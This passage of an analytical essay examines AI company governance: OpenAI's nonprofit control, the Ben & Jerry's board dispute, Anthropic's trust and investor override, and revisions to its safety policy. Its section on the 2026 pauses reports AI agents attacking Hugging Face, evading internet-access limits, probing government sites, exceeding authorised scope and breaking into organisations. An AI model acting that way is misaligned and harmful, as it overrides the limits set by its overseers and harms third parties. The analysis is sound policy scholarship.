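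OpenAI reversed course in May and told its employees that the nonprofit would keep control. It attributed the change to conversations with civic leaders and with the two attorneys general, whose approval it needed. The attorneys general also insisted on further rights for the nonprofit, which OpenAI included in the structure it adopted that October.

OpenAI did not keep the cap in its old form. In October 2025 it announced that all its shareholders now owned the same kind of ordinary stock. Most observers took this to mean that the cap was gone, but *Not for Private Gain* objected in November that OpenAI had not disclosed what limits, if any, remained.

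How much the nonprofit lost depends on the old caps on investors' returns, which OpenAI mostly kept private. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money. At that multiple, Microsoft could have received $1.3 trillion on its roughly $13 billion before the nonprofit received any excess. But press reports put the cap on Microsoft's first $1 billion at 20 times, or $20 billion. With caps that low, the nonprofit would have started to collect much sooner.

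The investors' reported conditions concerned the cap, and they appear to have got what they wanted on it. The attorneys general insisted on nonprofit control but allowed the cap to be removed. Few people with the power to refuse the deal had defended the cap.

### Whether guardians know enough

Even guardians who could resist all this pressure might make bad decisions. Weiss distinguishes two ways a company's leaders can harm society. They may have a conflict of interest and release a dangerous product because they will profit from it, or they may lack competence and misjudge a product despite meaning well. Removing guardians' financial stake addresses the conflict of interest but doesn't make them more competent.

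Weiss divides competence into technical skill (understanding how a system works and might fail) and policy skill (understanding what it could do to society). The mix a board needs depends on the product. A program that chooses music is easy to understand, but its effect on a country's culture is hard to predict, so judging it mainly takes policy skill, which outsiders may have. An AI system that controls nuclear missiles clearly must not escape human control, but judging whether it might takes technical skill. The engineers who built it will usually know more about that than outsiders, even if they also stand to profit from the system.

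Asking those engineers for advice only partly closes the gap. If a founder correctly tells the guardians that a new feature is safe, but they cannot follow the reasoning, they may suspect greed and block a useful product. They have less reason to doubt a founder who warns against the company's own product, so insiders' advice is more trustworthy when they urge caution.

This argument is strongest for a young startup whose founders hold most of the technical knowledge. At a company with thousands of employees, no founder knows everything, and guardians can hire or appoint experts. By February 2026, OpenAI's nonprofit board included Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning. In 2023 it had included Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The directors' failure that November was not foreseeing how their staff and Microsoft would react.

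Guardians also need to know what is happening inside the company. Fried and Reiter note that OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. Caputo found a similar weakness in the company's formal procedures as of October 2024. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to alert OpenAI's leaders and the board. The board could overrule the chief executive on safety, but it relied on this group to tell it when it should. The chief executive appointed the group after consulting the board, its membership changed every year, and nothing protected its members from dismissal.

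Caputo suggests modelling safety teams on independent government agencies such as the US Federal Reserve. The board would approve appointments to the teams, their members would be protected from dismissal, and the company would set aside money for their work that did not depend on its growth. He accepts that this would slow decisions and use resources that could go towards useful products. The arrangement would also help with informal control, since employees whose pay did not depend on growth would have less to lose by speaking up.

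### How far the critique holds

Poor preparation might explain the board's defeat in 2023 better than any flaw in nonprofit control. The directors had time to build a case. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for them of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, RTÉ reported. Toner testified that the dismissal stemmed from no single event, but from a pattern involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. Murati told the court that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings", ABC7 News reported.

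The directors did little to win support for that case. Altman testified that they gave him almost no reason beyond saying that he had not been forthcoming, according to Quartz (2026). They gave Microsoft, the company's largest investor, no time to prepare. They chose an interim chief executive who shared some of their complaints, but they replaced her within two days and she signed the letter against them. A better-prepared board might have agreed on a successor in advance, explained itself to Microsoft and published its reasons.

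The board had a reason for secrecy, however, since directors who believe their chief executive misleads people will hesitate to confide in colleagues who might warn him. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that the governance structure also contributed, because directors with no shareholders to answer to and little contact with daily work may not have foreseen how employees and Microsoft would react. If that is right, insulation from investors made the board's mistake more likely. But an insulated board can still talk regularly to staff and suppliers without giving them votes.

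OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft was also unusually concentrated. Anthropic has taken large investments from both Google and Amazon, so it might more easily survive a threat from either. Weiss declines to judge guardians in general by these companies' records, because two cases are too few to separate the effects of a structure from the peculiarities of a firm. The 2023 defeat proves that staff and a supplier acting together can overwhelm guardians with full legal control, but not that they would have beaten a board that had prepared for their opposition.

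The nonprofit's directors controlled OpenAI when it announced a plan to end their control, and they could have refused, so poor preparation cannot explain what happened in 2025. Public criticism and Musk's lawsuit added to the pressure on the company, but only the two attorneys general could withhold an approval that it needed. Nonprofit control probably survived because they intervened. They could do so because OpenAI had begun as a charity and the nonprofit still had formal powers for them to defend, although those powers had not been enough to save Toner's board.

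Such help is not guaranteed. Weiss cites research by Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg suggesting that attorneys general often supervise nonprofits weakly and lack the resources to do more. A company less famous than OpenAI might not have attracted the attention of three Nobel laureates or two attorneys general.

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent for a state to supervise. Its legal advisers have written that the company can sue to enforce the terms of its trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The Harvard Law Review chapter describes this arrangement as curious, because stockholders might well sue trustees who damaged the company but would have little reason to sue trustees who let it release a profitable and unsafe product.

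## Guardians who answer to no one, and the clause that lets investors remove them

Guardians who do stand up to investors can harm them and also bring about the opposite of what the guardians wanted. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", and they call the risk of it "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the first company where they think it happened.

A chief executive who makes a bad decision can lose a bonus or the job. Investors have no such power over guardians who choose their own successors, so a guardian who misreads the mission or takes a step that backfires may stay in office for years. Fried and Reiter consider the arrangement to have worked as intended if guardians cost investors money but advance the mission.

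### The Ben & Jerry's case

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their ice-cream company in Vermont in 1978 and kept control of it after it went public in 1984. By 1999 its stock had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and in 2000 the conglomerate Unilever bought the company. To close the deal, Unilever agreed to share power with an independent board.

Unilever appointed the chief executive and two of the board's 11 directors, and kept responsibility for finance and operations. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and one of them could be removed only if a majority of the nine requested it. The board looked after the company's social mission and charitable giving. It could also block any use or licensing of the trademark that most directors reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity.

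This arrangement lasted two decades without an open fight. The company released flavours to support progressive causes, and the directors say they talked Unilever out of closing a Vermont factory in 2008. They also considered suing Unilever more than once.

The open fight began over sales in territory Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had held a licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and that territory since the late 1980s. Around 2014, activists began pressing the board to end sales in the territory. Anuradha Mittal, who ran a nonprofit called the Oakland Institute, became chair in 2018. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. An amended licence that October covered only "the State of Israel", but Zinger kept selling beyond the 1967 borders. He apparently had little choice, because Israeli law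 forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location.

On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022, because sales in the territories were inconsistent with its values. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC that this did not reflect its position.

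At least half a dozen US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued both companies, two groups of plaintiffs filed class actions in Israel, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation. Nelson Peltz, an investor known for buying into underperforming companies and pressing for changes, advised Unilever's chief executive to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022.

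By then Unilever had bypassed the directors, whose power had been to refuse Zinger a new licence. In June 2022 it settled with him by giving him everything he needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew and Arabic brand names, which made a new licence unnecessary.

Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever in July 2022 and again in November 2024, accusing it of breaking the acquisition agreement. Fried and Reiter count three legal proceedings between the directors and Unilever, one of which was still open in May 2026. Unilever also dismissed Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, and Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of firing him for supporting the brand's political activism. Greenfield quit during the dispute (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

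In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream businesses as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, so Ben & Jerry's directors could no longer cost Unilever anything. That December, Ben & Jerry's ousted Mittal and set new term limits for directors. Fried and Reiter class the independent directors as fully insulated guardians, but most had left by the time the paper came out in May 2026, within five years of defying Unilever.

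### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk are different

Two much larger companies, the chocolate maker Hershey and the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, each have outside investors and a controlling owner with a charitable purpose. Fried and Reiter set them aside because those owners want much the same thing as the investors. The Hershey Trust supports a school for children from poor families, the Novo Nordisk Foundation pays for scientific research and other good causes, and both rely on their company's profits. A trustee who gave up $100 million of Hershey's profit for the good of society would be taking part of that money from the school.

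A guardian at an AI company may have to reject a product because of what the product does, no matter how much money it would bring in. Fried and Reiter also exclude Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, whose owners have a mission but no outside investors to overrule.

The distinction is reasonable but a matter of degree. Like the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the OpenAI Foundation has a stake in the company it oversees, which should make its directors less likely to overreach.

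Fried and Reiter nonetheless think OpenAI's 2025 restructuring did little to reduce the risk. The Foundation can also veto major transactions, and all but one of its directors sit on the company's board. Fried told Gioino that the current directors are "probably not going to do anything crazy", but that the arrangement has to work for decades, under successors who may be less agreeable. At Ben & Jerry's, the first independent directors came from the board that had approved the sale, and Mittal became chair eighteen years later.

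### How much two failures can prove

Fried and Reiter are right that the dispute hurt Unilever, but it is hard to say by how much. They report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, and Gioino gives a fall of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Unilever also published disappointing results in the week of the announcement, and a press report that Fried and Reiter cite attributed the fall to rising commodity prices. Gioino's figure covers a longer period, so more unrelated events could have affected it. The states' pension funds sold almost $1 billion of holdings, which is small for a company then worth about $150 billion. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, but Reuters linked this to a failed bid for a business owned by the drug company GSK and to Peltz's arrival.

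Whether the directors betrayed the company's mission depends on how one reads it. Fried and Reiter argue that the mission historically concerned matters such as sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and that the company's articles called it "nonpartisan". But the directors could cite the same articles, which mention eliminating injustices in "local, national and international communities". A narrower mandate might have prevented the dispute, or at least made it easier for a court to settle.

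The directors lost the power to stop Zinger from selling in the territories in future, which is a serious defeat, but they did not cause his sales there. He had been selling there for decades and would probably have continued under a renewed licence if the board had done nothing. It is therefore also an exaggeration to say that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

Elise-Aimee van den Hoek, then a law student at New York University, took a more favourable view of guardians in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (2025), which compared ways of protecting a company's mission. She found the independent board "surprisingly resilient" and far more effective than contractual promises about how Unilever would behave. She thought the founders' real mistake was selling the company at all. The directors left not long afterwards, which weakens her case, but the board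 still had twenty years of influence over a company that somebody else owned, more than most guardians could expect.

#### The evidence from OpenAI

OpenAI is the second failure in Fried and Reiter's argument. Its investors only came close to losing everything in November 2023, so the claim of double trouble depends mainly on harm to the mission. Altman stayed while safety-minded directors and researchers left, from which Fried tentatively infers that "overall safety has been harmed".

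Nobody can know how safe OpenAI would have become if the board had not dismissed Altman. Some of the researchers might have left anyway, as Anthropic's founders did in 2020 without any boardroom crisis. The directors' motives are also in dispute. Fried and Reiter say the directors acted "apparently" at least in part for safety reasons, while Toner's testimony stressed Altman's resistance to oversight and doubts about his honesty. Directors chosen by investors also dismiss chief executives they cannot trust. If distrust was the main reason, the episode is weaker evidence that guardians can take a mission too far.

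Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, but he does not say which dispute or for which side. That is a reason to compare the paper's account with others, especially where it relies on court filings. For instance, the accusation that Mittal became "recklessly" focused on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict comes from a brief by Unilever's lawyers.

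The two cases show only that fully insulated guardians can make serious mistakes that nobody has a regular way to correct. Fried and Reiter do not claim that such guardians always fail, and they say they do not know whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians.

### How Anthropic's investor override works

During OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. The investor override is one reason for such confidence. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways to make major changes to the trust or its powers:

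- The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change.
- The trustees and the company's directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board.
- A supermajority of the stockholders can make a change without the trustees' consent.

The last of these is the override, which, according to Fried and Reiter, lets investors with a large enough majority end the trust and remove the directors it elected. Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the required supermajority would rise over time, so investors could correct a mistake in the trust's design fairly easily at first but would find it harder to weaken the trust later, when its decisions might matter more.

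The size of that majority is the most important missing fact about the arrangement. Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026 that the full details were not public. The cover of the prospectus Anthropic filed that October gives no figure for the override.

#### What it deters and what it costs

The override can restrain the trustees even if no one uses it. Suppose the directors the trust elected want to delay a new model by six months, and large stockholders object. If the trustees believe the objectors could reach the required majority, they might settle for two months rather than risk losing the trust and its say in all later decisions. Fried expects this kind of retreat, telling Gioino that guardians will "back off" if investors really dislike their plans.

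This makes a repeat of the OpenAI crisis less likely, but it also leaves the public somewhat less protected. In the example, the public loses four months of testing, and no vote or announcement records it. Investors also have more reason to threaten the trust when more money is at stake, so the trustees are weakest when caution is most expensive.

The threat of an override has limits, partly because a board can dismiss a chief executive in one video call, whereas organising a stockholder vote takes longer. The threat could have made OpenAI's directors hesitate in 2023, but an override could not have reversed their decision that afternoon. Trustees also have no money at stake, so the threat works only if they value their future influence. A trustee who thought one release more dangerous than anything that might come later would have little reason to back down. Fried acknowledges that nobody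 has tested the override in practice.

### Who could use the override after the listing

When a few large investors owned much of Anthropic, they might have been able to form a supermajority. The stock market listing spread the shares among many more people and gave the founders their special voting share. That share was a late addition. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of the prospectus and notes that the first had no founder share.

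The founders' influence over the override depends on whether their 50.1% of the general vote counts towards it. If it does, outside investors cannot reach a supermajority without them, because all the other votes total only 49.9%. The founders would still need some of those votes, and how many depends on the threshold. The thresholds in this table are hypothetical.

| Votes needed for the override | Votes the founders need from others | As a share of all other votes |
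|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9.9% | About a fifth |
| 75% | 24.9% | About half |
| 90% | 39.9% | About four-fifths |

On this reading, "investor override" is a slightly misleading name for the clause, because the people most likely to use it run the company. The founders could protect the trust from impatient investors by refusing to join them. They could also campaign against the trust themselves if it elected directors who wanted to replace Dario Amodei. The people the trust is supposed to watch over would then have the most power to remove it.

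The founders' veto depends on their staying united. According to Legal 500, if they cannot agree, the votes on their special share are cast in proportion to everyone else's. A 75% threshold would then require 75% of the other votes, which outside investors could reach by themselves.

The founders would have less power if only ordinary shares counted. Financial Express lists between 241 million and 246 million Class A shares for each of the seven founders, including some stock options, or about 1.7 billion in total. At the opening price of $111.50, these shares were worth about $190 billion, a little under a tenth of the company. With a 75% threshold, outside investors could outvote the founders only if holders of more than four-fifths of the other voting shares agreed.

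Many small stockholders never vote, which would make a 75% threshold harder to reach. If the rule counts all voting shares and the owners of a fifth of them don't vote, 94% of the remaining shares must be voted in favor. Anthropic's business partners are unlikely to decide the outcome, because most of their stock is Class N, which normally carries no votes. But those shares generally gain votes when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a large sale could create a new bloc of voters.

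Outside investors might also have a reason to keep trustees they were unhappy with. If the trust's board seats passed to a general stockholder vote after an override, the founders' 50.1% would decide who filled them, and the founders could end up choosing the whole board. Once the founders lost their special share, this reason would disappear and the override would become much more useful to outside investors.

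### The dilemma for a lawmaker

Legislators who required guardians would have to decide whether investors could remove them. The power to remove guardians gives investors some protection against a board like Ben & Jerry's, but it usually means guardians can insist on only as much caution as large stockholders will tolerate. Guardians whom investors can't remove can protect the public even when doing so is very expensive, but nobody can easily correct them if they are wrong.

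Investors will resist full insulation. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose it. According to Gioino, the companies that Murati and Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI have no guardians. Fried also thinks that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen its terms if its structure made a stock market listing difficult. Even when guardians behave well, managers in a fast-moving business must spend time winning their agreement.

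The argument for accepting these drawbacks is stronger for AI companies than for Ben & Jerry's. When the directors of Ben & Jerry's overreached, most of the financial damage fell on Unilever's stockholders. If the guardians of an AI company do too little, much of the damage could fall on people who own no shares in it. A legislator who took that danger seriously might reasonably accept a higher risk of overreach. But insulated guardians can make mistakes that harm the public as well as investors, and if Fried is right about OpenAI, its guardians' mistake left the public less safe.

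One possible compromise is a high threshold for the override, so that investors could remove guardians only if nearly all investors agreed. But as Anthropic's listing shows, the same clause can protect outside investors or strengthen the founders, depending on which shares count and who owns them. If a law fixed only the percentage, a company could later change the balance of power by issuing a new class of stock.

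## Whether voluntary safeguards spread and hold under competition

AI companies have cited their own safeguards as a reason for governments not to legislate. Caputo notes that OpenAI and others argued for self-regulation when they opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the most capable AI models, and that Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 partly on those grounds. That argument works only if most leading developers adopt safeguards and keep them when a rival gains ground.

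### How many developers have guardians

Of the nine developers in this table, only OpenAI and Anthropic have guardians.

| Developer | Legal form | Who controls the board | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware public benefit corporation | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Yes, fully insulated |
| Anthropic | Listed Delaware public benefit corporation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority, though accounts differ on one seat; the founders can decide the rest | Yes, partly insulated |
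| Google | Part of Alphabet, a listed Delaware corporation | Its two founders, through shares with ten votes each | None |
| Meta | Listed US corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with ten votes each | None |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a Texas corporation | Elon Musk | None |
| Mistral | Private French company | Founders and investors | None known |
| Safe Superintelligence | Private US company | Founders and investors | None |
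| DeepSeek | Private Chinese company | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | None known |
| Alibaba | Listed Cayman Islands company | A partnership of senior managers, which nominates most directors | None |

Several of the other companies also limit outside investors' power. Founder control lets one person choose caution, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for insisting on it. Zuckerberg, for example, could delay a Meta model for a year, and the other stockholders could not vote him out. But he could also release it the next day, and most of his wealth depends on Meta's share price.

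OpenAI inherited its guardians from its years as a nonprofit, and Anthropic's stockholders can remove that company's guardians. Fried and Reiter know of no third AI company with guardians, so it seems no AI developer has set out to raise money under guardians its investors could never remove.

#### What happened at xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's PBC, with the stated purpose of having a positive effect on society and the environment. Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its progress every year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

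xAI did not keep this status. State records show that it gave it up in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounts from CNBC's reporting. The change attracted so little notice that a law review article a year later, Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), still grouped xAI with OpenAI and Anthropic as startups with unusual structures.

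Benefit-corporation status had never let anyone overrule Musk, so giving it up mainly deprived the public of an annual report. But the episode shows how easily a company can abandon a legal form when no outside body has to approve the change. OpenAI, by contrast, had to negotiate with two attorneys general for months.

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares that carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board, and Musk chooses those directors as long as he holds most of that class's votes. He held 85.1% of all SpaceX votes in May, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

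#### Safety policies spread further

Companies have been much quicker to copy one another's written safety policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. They add that these policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

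A likely reason is that a safety policy leaves the same people in charge. A chief executive who adopts one promises to test models and protect them in certain ways, and can usually propose changes later, whereas accepting guardians gives other people the power to say no. The spread of safety policies is therefore good evidence that voluntary rules can become common, but weak evidence that guardians will.

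### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) originally defined levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and matched each level with safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic promised to stop training if a model was about to reach a level before the matching safeguards were ready. The system required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

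The promise always had exceptions. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception considerably by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same danger levels without equivalent protections. The May 2025 version also covered models that needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could put in place immediately. Anthropic would reduce the risk to acceptable levels by other means until those safeguards were ready.

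On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. Its main reason was that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but said it wanted to prepare for it.

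Anthropic gave further reasons when it announced the change (2026). Tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger level. For example, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they could help anyone build a weapon, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the end. The US government had shown little interest in safety rules. Some of the highest safeguards also seemed impossible for a single company to achieve, since the research organisation RAND had described the strictest level of security against theft as "currently not possible".

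#### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay development or release in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. This roughly means a model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost or that signals a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

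- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for safety. It will delay until it matches them.

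This leaves out the situation most people worry about, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause. Anthropic's log of changes (2026) records a clarification in April that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. That was never in doubt, and being free to pause puts no pressure on a company that would rather continue.

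#### Whether the reason is a good one

Anthropic's argument holds only if its rivals would become more dangerous if it stopped racing, perhaps because nobody would share safety research with them or press for regulation any longer. Their being more careless than Anthropic is not enough. Suppose three companies are racing, and the careful one adds 1 percentage point a year to the risk of a catastrophe while the others add 2 each, for a total of about 5%. If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 4%. If its stopping also raised each rival's contribution to 3 points, the total would be 6%.

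All these numbers are invented, and nobody has good real ones. The company making the estimate also earns more if the estimate favors continuing.

The policy partly addresses this. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it explains why it thinks its models' benefits justify their risks. The chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report, decide on any resulting plans for development or release, and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that rivals would create the risk anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

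That gives the Trust something close to a veto where competitive pressure is strongest, but the power is fragile. Managers draft the report, so they have the first say on how much its case depends on rivals. The board also only has to consult the Trust before rewriting the policy. The same rule applied in February, so the trustees should have had a chance to object to dropping the pause commitment, but they could not have blocked it by themselves.

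#### A broken promise or an honest correction

Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He concedes that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had committed itself irrevocably.

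Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also note that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a danger level, because doing so could trigger a costly pause. But a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, which a worrying paragraph in a Risk Report cannot do. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitment but not the new reports.

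The rewrite is better evidence about whether companies keep promises of future sacrifice than about whether they keep protections they have already built, because Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Once a model reached that threshold, the old policy required the company to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The new policy removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one.

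Earlier revisions had also loosened rules as they began to constrain Anthropic. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic published these changes itself and gave a plausible reason each time. It has also tightened rules, as in April 2026, when it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. But a company that writes, interprets and amends its own rules will usually find a plausible reason to loosen one that becomes burdensome.

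### The pauses of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped valuable work later that year, which anyone who thinks competition makes restraint impossible has to explain.

OpenAI acted first, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Six days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time.

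In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause. It said it would stop the training run involved in a new incident, along with all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that had got around limits on its internet access on September 20, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would restart only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. It is unclear whether it had met that condition by December.

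OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report of September 28, wrote that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the most impressive of OpenAI's decisions because the company gave up a finished product on the basis of its own tests.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. On August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities. For several weeks, it had also paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings where models practise tasks. It is unclear when the outside evaluations resumed.

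#### Who made these decisions

Both companies presented these steps as their own decisions. No public record appears to show that OpenAI's board or its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), or Anthropic's board or Trust, ordered any of them. Managers most likely made the decisions at Anthropic, where the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on most such questions. OpenAI's SSC could have required the company to shelve a release, but the news reports do not establish whether it did.

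When managers order a pause after an accident, they show that they are willing to stop under some conditions. The pause does not show whether the guardians would overrule investors, because investors may want it too. A company whose models break into other organisations faces lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers, so a short pause may be its most profitable response. Meta has no guardians, yet Zuckerberg said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

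The pauses with known lengths were also short. SpaceX disclosed in its filing that Anthropic was paying it $1.25 billion a month for computing power, Axios reported. That is $15 billion a year to one supplier. A company with such bills can afford to pause part of its training for a few weeks. Pausing for a year while rivals caught up would be a much harder decision if it had to keep paying, and no frontier developer has yet paused for that long.

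### What the guardians' silence proves

OpenAI's nonprofit board did overrule management once, when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, and it lost. Since then, no public record seems to show the SSC or the Trust stopping a release or a training run that managers wanted. There are several possible explanations:

- Managers and guardians agreed, so nobody had to overrule anyone.
- Managers expected an objection and changed their plans before making a proposal.
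- Guardians objected in private, and managers gave way without announcing it.
- Guardians had doubts but kept quiet, or raised them and then backed down.

Guardians are doing their job in the second and third cases and failing in the fourth, but outsiders couldn't tell these three cases apart. A company that wants to appear united has little reason to publish its internal arguments.

The record is also short. OpenAI's current structure dates only from October 2025. Suppose a committee that worked well would clash publicly with management in one year out of five, while a useless one never would. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should become only slightly more doubtful after a year without a clash, lowering the chance that the committee works from 50% to about 44%. After ten such years, they should put it at about 10%.

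Given this silence, nobody can cite the restraint of 2026 as proof that guardians work, although the silence does not show that they are useless either. The burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to rely on guardians instead of legislation. Better evidence would be a documented case in which guardians overruled managers who wanted to release a profitable model and had not been embarrassed by an accident. The companies could make such evidence easier to find by publishing how often the SSC or the Trust has asked for a delay, even without naming the models.

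### Outside evaluators inside the companies

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay Dario Amodei published on September 12, 2026, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Musk posted "Dario is right" but made no commitment for SpaceX. By the end of the month, six technology companies had also signed the voluntary White House Accord, which covers outside auditors.

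The chief executives announced the evaluator commitments after a summer of accidents, though no accident forced this step. Under competition, this promise is easier to make and keep than a promise to pause, because a company can admit evaluators and continue training. It is unclear whether any evaluators had started work under these pledges by December.

Evaluators working inside a company could notice problems that a later review would miss. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, though the Trust can ask for one at other times. Those reviewers see a document the company has already written, while an evaluator working alongside its staff could see a troubling test result the day it arrives.

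The evaluators' usefulness will depend on whom they are allowed to inform. If they can report directly to the SSC or the Trust, rather than only to the chief executive, they would give part-time guardians an independent source of information. OpenAI's board lacked such a source when it learned of ChatGPT's release after the fact. If evaluators could also publish their findings, outsiders might finally learn whether guardians act on what they know.

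## What a legal requirement for insulated governance could contain

A company that holds back a risky model may lose business to a rival that releases one. The main argument for legislation is that a rule binding every company would remove this disadvantage.

### Why a rule might need to bind everyone

Alder and Birch are two invented AI companies. Each can either hold back risky models until testing is complete or race. The table gives their yearly profits in made-up units. Both earn more if both hold back than if both race, perhaps because an accident at either would scare customers away from both.

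| | Birch holds back | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder holds back | 8 each | Alder 4, Birch 10 |
| Alder races | Alder 10, Birch 4 | 6 each |

If Birch holds back, Alder earns 8 by doing the same and 10 by racing. If Birch races, Alder earns 4 by holding back and 6 by racing. Alder earns 2 more by racing in either case, and the same is true for Birch. Both therefore race and earn 6, although both could have earned 8 by holding back.

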